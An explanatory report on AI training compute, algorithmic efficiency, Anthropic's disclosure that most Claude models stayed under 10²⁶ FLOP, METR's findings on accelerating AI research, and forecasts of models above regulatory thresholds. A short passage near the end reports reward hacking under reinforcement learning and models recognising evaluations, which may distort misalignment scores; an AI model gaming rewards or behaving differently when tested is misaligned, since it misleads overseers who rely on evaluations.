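Epoch's estimate of fivefold growth a year can be right even though growth measured from GPT-3 or GPT-4 is slower. Both models used far more compute than others of their time, so a trend line that starts at either one rises slowly, just as AlphaGo Zero flattened the trend for earlier systems. Epoch's line follows the five largest models, including those from companies that started far behind OpenAI and were catching up. Training compute has therefore grown faster for the top group than for its leader since 2023.

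### Smaller models, 2023 to 2025

For about two years after GPT-4, the leading developers mostly released smaller models. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that Google had released no new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year earlier. It also reported that Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, for "later this year", and then removed the promise from its website.

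Test results gave developers a reason to hold the large models back. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the older and larger Claude 3.0 Opus on several benchmarks, and Google judged the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro to be about as good as 1.0 Ultra. The smaller models were also cheaper for customers. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

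Reporters and analysts disagreed about whether the large models had failed. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large runs, and that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well, that Anthropic had chosen to use it to write synthetic data and score answers, and that this made Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better.

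Later figures partly support both accounts. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has since compared it with OpenAI's other models using its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 137 for GPT-4.5, so the much larger pretraining run produced a better model. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released before GPT-4.5, scored 142.5 with nearly the same pretraining result as GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning had improved the score more than the larger pretraining run had, and at that time it took far less compute.

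In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the chart that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5. He also noted that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which may distort the comparison, and that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

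Anthropic's models show the same plateau. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. On his blog in March 2025, Willison (2025) published a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40 percent of 16-bit peak, $20 million to $50 million pays for 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models available two years after GPT-4, therefore took about as much compute to train as GPT-4 did.

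Chip memory also limits the size of the model a developer can serve to customers. All of a model's parameters must sit in fast memory while it runs, including the experts that a given token doesn't use. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes, enough for at most 640 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, guesses at model sizes starting from this kind of limit. It suggests 300 billion to 900 billion parameters for GPT-5, which had to run on such servers, and 3 trillion for Claude Opus 4, which probably ran on racks of Amazon chips with 6 terabytes. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's much larger model of 2026, might have 10 trillion and run on Google's newest chips.

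These numbers are guesses, but the memory limit behind them is real. It gave developers with enough chips to train a very large model a reason to wait for newer hardware before releasing one. The economics of serving a model and the gains from reinforcement learning explain the lull better than a failure of large runs does.

Training compute can grow even when model size doesn't, since a developer can train a small model on more text, but in this case the compute record also rose slowly for a while. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 16 months earlier, while growth of 5 times a year would have given about nine times as much. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 then both passed 10²⁶ in the same month of 2025. A smooth line through the five largest models hides this period of slow growth and the jump that followed.

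Loss began to fall again once the larger models arrived. Thezvi dates the start of the decline at OpenAI to GPT-5.3. 机器之心 reports that loss at Anthropic fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for the Mythos preview in April 2026, and then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of its better models had not taken much more compute, contrary to what outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the loss figures for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and not exceed each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

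According to backslashN's summary of the post, Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less". Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X the same day that the limit applied to most Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He clarified that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This makes the claim stronger than one about pretraining alone, since reinforcement learning may now account for a large share of training compute.

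Anthropic gave an upper limit but no figures for individual models. The limit was still informative because some outside estimates had exceeded it. Nesov had estimated the compute for Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on their price and Anthropic's probable profit. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimate to about a quarter of that.

His earlier guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. Under the counting rule, that gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He also now thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and that its chips ran further below their peak speed than he had assumed. Both sets of assumptions were consistent with the prices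 he started from, so prices alone could not have settled which was right.

Guesses for Mythos had been higher still. The LessWrong discussion that suggested 10 trillion parameters was about models large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of how quickly Mythos improved on earlier models, named increased training compute as a likely cause. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details.

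The disclosure does not rule out 10²⁷ for Mythos, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and Anthropic did not name them. Nesov reads it as compatible with more than 10²⁶ for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He takes the models below the limit to include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, and these would be the ones that had pushed the frontier. The five 2026 releases for which 机器之心 lists a loss are all Mythos, Fable or Opus 5.5 models, so he may be exempting all of Anthropic's strongest public models. McCandlish's wording would also fit a smaller set of exceptions.

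Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same loss, 0.250, which suggests that they share a base model, so the figure may apply to both. It is a third of the earlier guesses but still three times the limit. The method that overestimated Opus by a factor of four could easily have overestimated Mythos too.

The statement also does not cover three models that Anthropic has trained but not released. 机器之心 gives their losses as 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, and the last, from November, is the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally. Kaplan and McCandlish did not say whether their totals include the compute used to write synthetic data or to train a larger model that a smaller one learned from. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos in this way. If it did, and the total leaves out Mythos's training, the total would be correct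 for Opus 4.8's own training but would understate the compute needed to create it.

Anthropic had something to gain from the disclosure. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the company has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The disclosure helps that case by showing that capable models can stay under the present threshold. McCandlish also said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the information hurt the company competitively. The 2025 statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with the disclosure and came well before the dispute over thresholds. There is little reason to doubt the claimed upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP.

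The disclosure is compatible with the trend in the largest runs, because most Claude models were probably never part of that trend. A model below 10²⁶ FLOP would rank behind Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and would fall outside the top five if one more model were larger. The trend would be in doubt if Epoch's sample contained Claude models with estimates well above 10²⁶. Estimates that Epoch derives from benchmark scores would be the most likely to be wrong, because they run too high for a developer with unusually efficient methods, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

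The compute of the largest known training run gives better evidence that growth has slowed. It grew about 3.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 with only about twice its compute. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the largest run of September 2026 would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the top of the estimated range for Astra. The slowdown is probable but uncertain, because the estimates for both models are imprecise and there may be a larger closed model that has no estimate.

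In his post, Kaplan questions whether run size is a good sign of how capable a model is. As 机器之心 reports it, he thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because it would need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If several developers did this, the record for a single run could stop rising while AI research used more compute every year.

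Anthropic does not yet seem to be following this trend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 5 times a year, compute grows about 20 percent in six weeks, so the delay itself would hardly show on a chart. Nesov expects the run to begin in January 2027 and to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from the 6 × 10²⁷ he previously expected. It would be one of the largest runs known, but if Anthropic released the model in July 2027, two years after Grok 4, its training compute would be only an eighth of what growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 implies.

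## Compute adjusted for better methods

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about as much compute to train as GPT-4 but was a much better model because Anthropic could draw on two more years of improvements in methods. Researchers keep finding cleaner training data, model designs that learn more from the same text, and better ways to divide compute between a larger model and more text. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to a model's quality unless the reader also knows when its developer trained it.

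Effective compute corrects for this. It multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 in a base year. If developers later need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency is 10, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. Two models with the same effective compute should perform about equally well, even if they were trained in different years.

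### How fast the requirement falls

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and find the least compute that had reached it by each date. They then fit a line to the logarithm of that compute, as in the surveys of compute growth. The halving time is how long the compute takes to fall by half. If it is h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(t/h) in t months.

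*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training text, and extended it so that the same size and training text could give better performance in later years. Growth in compute still contributed more to the total improvement over the period than better methods did.

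GPT-3 and GPT-4 show what the interval means in practice. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3 and took 68 times as much compute.

| Halving time | Gain from methods in 34 months | Growth in effective compute | GPT-4's compute in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 111× | 7,500× | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 8 months | 19× | 1,300× | 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 14 months | 5.4× | 360× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

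In the central row, a developer using 2020 methods would have needed about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match GPT-4. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 after less than three years, and the gap widens with time. Effective compute is therefore much less certain than the FLOP count of a well-documented model.

A separate estimate from 2025 put algorithmic progress at a similar rate, a factor of about 3.5 a year. It is based on the relationship between training compute and a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models differ mainly in size, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

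### Savings that depend on scale

Researchers can measure how much compute an innovation saves by training small models with and without it, rather than by comparing published models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments of this kind. Together, the tested innovations cut the compute needed to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP by a factor of 7.9, compared with the LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

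Both figures can be right, because some innovations save more compute in larger runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the saving could be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the improvement in hardware. If the two small-scale figures cover the same innovations, the saving grows about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend would give a 22,000-fold saving at about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the compute used to train GPT-3. An extrapolation from two points over more than seven orders of magnitude is weak evidence, but it shows that a modest saving in a small experiment is compatible with a very large one in a large run.

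The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains from better methods, on a logarithmic scale and at the compute levels of 2023. The transformer's performance improves faster with added compute, so the LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of the transformer's compute to keep up. Most of the remaining gains come from a change in how developers split compute between model size and training text. They had followed a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, which favoured very large models, until DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that smaller models trained on more text did better.

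The simple formula for effective compute has two weaknesses. The efficiency factor depends on the size of the run as well as the date, so an average rate taken mostly from models far smaller than GPT-4 may not fit GPT-4. Progress is also uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. A forecaster who extrapolates an 8-month halving time is assuming that another change as large as the transformer will come soon enough to maintain that rate.

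### Frontier progress and catching up

Estimates also depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B on most standard tests. It took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, released five months earlier. Measured from GPT-4, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 2.9 a year, almost exactly Ho and colleagues' rate. Measured from Llama, it fell by a factor of about 350 a year. Most of the second figure reflects the gap between the two developers, because Meta had used more compute than the best methods of 2024 required.

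A larger analysis had the same problem. An analyst used models with known training compute and their scores on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines several benchmarks, to measure how quickly the least compute needed for each score fell. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and the average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 58. The analyst called this catch-up progress because it describes how fast later developers can match a score someone has already reached.

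A critic replied that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weaker methods with more compute. Earlier research had mostly tried to measure progress at the efficiency frontier, from the best methods of one year to the best of the next. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He also pointed out that individual score levels gave rates from 1.15 to more than 19,000 times a year, and that including Grok 4 produced a rate above 10¹⁶.

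The analyst then removed both models. The median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. But the analyst accepted that the data have a related weakness because they omit closed models without compute estimates. One of these, OpenAI's o1, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If o1 had an estimate, Grok 3 might never have counted as the model that used the least compute at its level, and the decline from there would have been less steep.

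Reasoning models make the measurement harder still. They can get a higher score by using more compute when they answer, so a fall in training compute may partly be a shift to inference. Developers also tune later models more closely to popular benchmarks, and more of the questions leak into training data over time. These effects make catch-up progress look faster than it is.

The analyst and the critic ended up closer than they began. The analyst's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The critic thought a factor of 3 a year was too low for catching up with existing models. He forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a factor of nearly 13.

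The catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon a smaller developer can match today's best models. It should not be used to calculate effective compute at the frontier, because inefficient models raise it and the leading developers already use much better methods. For those developers, the best-supported rate up to 2023 is about 3 times a year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some evidence suggests that methods have improved faster since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on a similar rise in time horizons, argues that companies got about two extra years of progress "for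 free", because their compute costs had not grown faster than before.

The question returned in 2026, when Anthropic's models began to improve faster again. After the company announced Claude Mythos, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that model's improvement, in which case the faster pace could not last.

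METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to check this against Anthropic's internal records while its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

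METR was firmer about the role of compute. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes it as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR attributes about 80 percent of the faster pace to AI tools that help Anthropic's researchers, but calls this share very uncertain. Training compute could still have contributed steadily to progress in both periods, because METR ruled it out only as the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits this finding.

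If training compute did not start growing faster, better methods must account for the whole speedup, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much they must have improved. Suppose that benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, that training compute grows 5-fold a year, as it does for the industry's largest models, and that better methods used to multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year. Effective compute then grew by 1.15 orders of magnitude a year. Doubling the pace of benchmark gains requires 2.3 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute still contributes 0.7, so methods must contribute 1.6, a 40-fold improvement each year.

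The same calculation gives about 6 times a year at the bottom of METR's range and 570 times at the top. The higher figure is hard to believe. Either the top of the range is too high or scores do not follow effective compute as simply as the calculation assumes, perhaps because reinforcement learning raises scores with relatively little compute.

The estimate of the speed-up is also sensitive to the choice of data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, so the case for a lasting change rests on unreleased models.

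Readers also have to trust METR more than they normally would. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress. It also acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. However, METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

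The cause of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than faster growth in compute, is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

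### Perplexity as a substitute

Estimating effective compute requires a FLOP count and an efficiency factor, and outsiders seldom know either for a closed model. Pachocki proposes measuring how well the pretrained model predicts text, which requires neither number and depends on both compute and methods. A developer with better methods could not stay under a limit on this measure by using fewer FLOP. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR and was speaking personally, as preferring the proposal to measuring compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

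To calculate perplexity, a program runs the model on text kept out of training and records the probability p that the model gave each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki reports that, on OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (2.1) began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

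Equal drops in loss need not mean equal progress, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it were 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed 16 percent of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31 percent.

Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test text and divide it into tokens differently, so Anthropic's loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not mean the model predicts text far better than GPT-4. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing the text into tokens the same way. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies that use different tokens, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text.

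OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. METR's account of Anthropic is nearly the reverse. The two companies may differ, but the measurements also differ, since METR looked at benchmark scores, which include the effects of post-training.

Kaplan's reply centres on that difference. According to IT之家, he compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

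| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Pachocki lists the same weakness in his own proposal, so the dispute is only about whether the measure is still good enough to base limits on.

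Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways. In Anthropic's own tests, models with larger pretraining runs behaved somewhat better. The automated score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which may account for some of the difference.

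One of the measures he prefers is benchmark scores taken after post-training, which would reflect the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But developers can tune their models to benchmarks, which was one reason to doubt the highest estimates of catch-up progress.

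## How training compute is spread across developers

The largest training runs show how fast compute has grown, but not how many developers can train at that scale. Governments also need to know how many developers can, because a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year.

A few models use most of the training compute in any one year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, added up the training compute of the notable models that Epoch AI lists for 2023 and got 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used 37 percent. Models that used at least a tenth as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, including Gemini itself, used 90 percent. Those that used between a tenth and a hundredth as much accounted for 9 percent, and those between a hundredth and a thousandth for about 1 percent.

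The number of models varies much less with size than total compute does. In 2023, developers released 5 notable models within a factor of about 3 of the largest, another 6 within a factor of 10, and another 6 within a factor of about 30. Compute is concentrated in the largest models because a model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute.

### Who has passed 10²⁵ FLOP

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave no specific figure for 8 of the models, so the last column covers the other 25.

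| Developer | Models | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (Inflection-2) |
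| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Doubao-pro) |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Metabrain) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Pangu Ultra) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. American companies trained 26 in total, and Chinese companies trained 4. Meta was still training Behemoth, so its figure was provisional.

Epoch's staff began with companies they knew had enough chips and with the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They also looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so the staff compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had the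 chips for a larger run, so Epoch listed both models.

This search misses models that developers keep private, and it can miss models that took a lot of compute but scored badly. Epoch names 22 other models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out, so the total could in principle be as high as 55.

Some of the 33 models may fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Epoch inferred the compute of some models from their benchmark scores, and when it tested this method, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. In two of the seven test cases, the error put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵. Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the list with an inferred 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of that size could put its true figure below the threshold.

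The list may also count some pretraining runs more than once. Epoch leaves out fine-tuned versions of a model already on the list, but it counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three models. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same base model.

### Above 10²⁶ FLOP

Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. The evidence that Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶ was weak even then, since Epoch thought it had probably taken between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's later statement that its frontier models have mostly stayed at or below 10²⁶ makes the lower part of that range more likely. GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10²⁶. Epoch estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ from the model's test scores, but the evidence about OpenAI's chips suggests about 2 × 10²⁶.

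There is reasonable evidence that four models, including Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The true number is almost certainly higher, because most closed models from 2026 have no estimate. Epoch does not infer compute from the scores of reasoning models, and nearly all leading models are now reasoning models.

Even when a developer publishes a model's size, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. K3 therefore has at least 50 billion active parameters (2.8 trillion × 16 / 896), and more if many parameters sit outside the experts. With 50 billion, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 33 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Without K3's token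 count, an outsider cannot tell whether it passed that threshold.

The EU could produce a better count from the notifications that developers must send the Commission, which draw on the developers' own records. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission once it is known that a model will reach the threshold, even if it hasn't yet. The count would leave out models that a company offers only outside the EU.

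### Two forecasts

Two forecasts of these counts appeared within six weeks of each other in spring 2025. They are not independent, because both used Epoch's database of notable models. They work in opposite directions, one starting from the largest run and the other from the total supply of compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of the cluster, its computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assigns every other model a fraction of that compute, based on the pattern of model sizes since 2010. Two further inputs set how many notable models appear each year and how many of them use compute within a factor of ten of the largest.

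The median scenario continues past trends. The largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, the number of notable models grows 18 percent a year, and the biggest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, spending stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest in training compute. In the aggressive scenario, the biggest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models come near the largest in 2030. Epoch first tried $2 trillion, but training all the models would have needed an implausibly large amount of power. Even at $1 trillion, training would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, about as much as the highest published forecast for all AI use.

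Kumar and Manning start from total AI compute and assume it grows 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from another researcher's detailed forecast, and 6.3, the growth of total training compute in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2023. They assign 40 percent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. The largest model gets between 5 and 50 percent of this training share. They divide the share among size classes in the pattern of past years, then draw models at random in each class until that class's compute is used up. They repeat this 1,000 times to get a range of results.

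The table shows the forecast number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all releases up to each date.

| End of year | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | – | 7 | 3–11 |
| 2026 | about 30 | 10–80 | 24 | 12–38 |
| 2027 | 80 | – | 47 | 27–81 |
| 2028 | – | – | 81 | 45–148 |
| 2029 | 235 | 61–528 | – | – |

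The medians are close until 2026 and then diverge, partly because Kumar and Manning allocate a smaller share of compute to training in 2027. As a result, training compute grows only about threefold that year.

Both forecasts had passed a test on past data, but neither test was demanding. Epoch used only data up to 2022 to predict the counts for 2024 and was off by an average of five models across four thresholds. That test extrapolated the compute trend directly, so it did not check the forecast's assumptions about spending. Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90 percent range. But they had set their inputs partly from those same years, and some ranges were very wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP by 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

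### The forecasts against the count

As of early December 2026, four models are known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, far below either median. Reaching even the low ends, 10 and 12, would take six to eight more by the end of the year. Several of the obvious candidates, which are Anthropic's Mythos models and the recent releases from Google and OpenAI, probably qualify, so the conservative scenario could still turn out right, but the medians look too high.

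The most likely reason is that both forecasts extended a trend from years when a better model usually meant a larger pretraining run, before reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve models. Developers also had reason to wait before attempting a very large run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to the spending. Epoch had said it was unclear how reasoning models would affect training compute.

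Kumar and Manning's forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has held up better, as far as anyone can check. Their median forecast was 45 models by the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 64, and 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have risen from 33 in June 2025 to 45 by the end of that year, matching the forecast, and would reach 69 by the end of 2026.

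These totals are not counts of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only outside the EU, and that companies that modify an existing model could also come under the rules.

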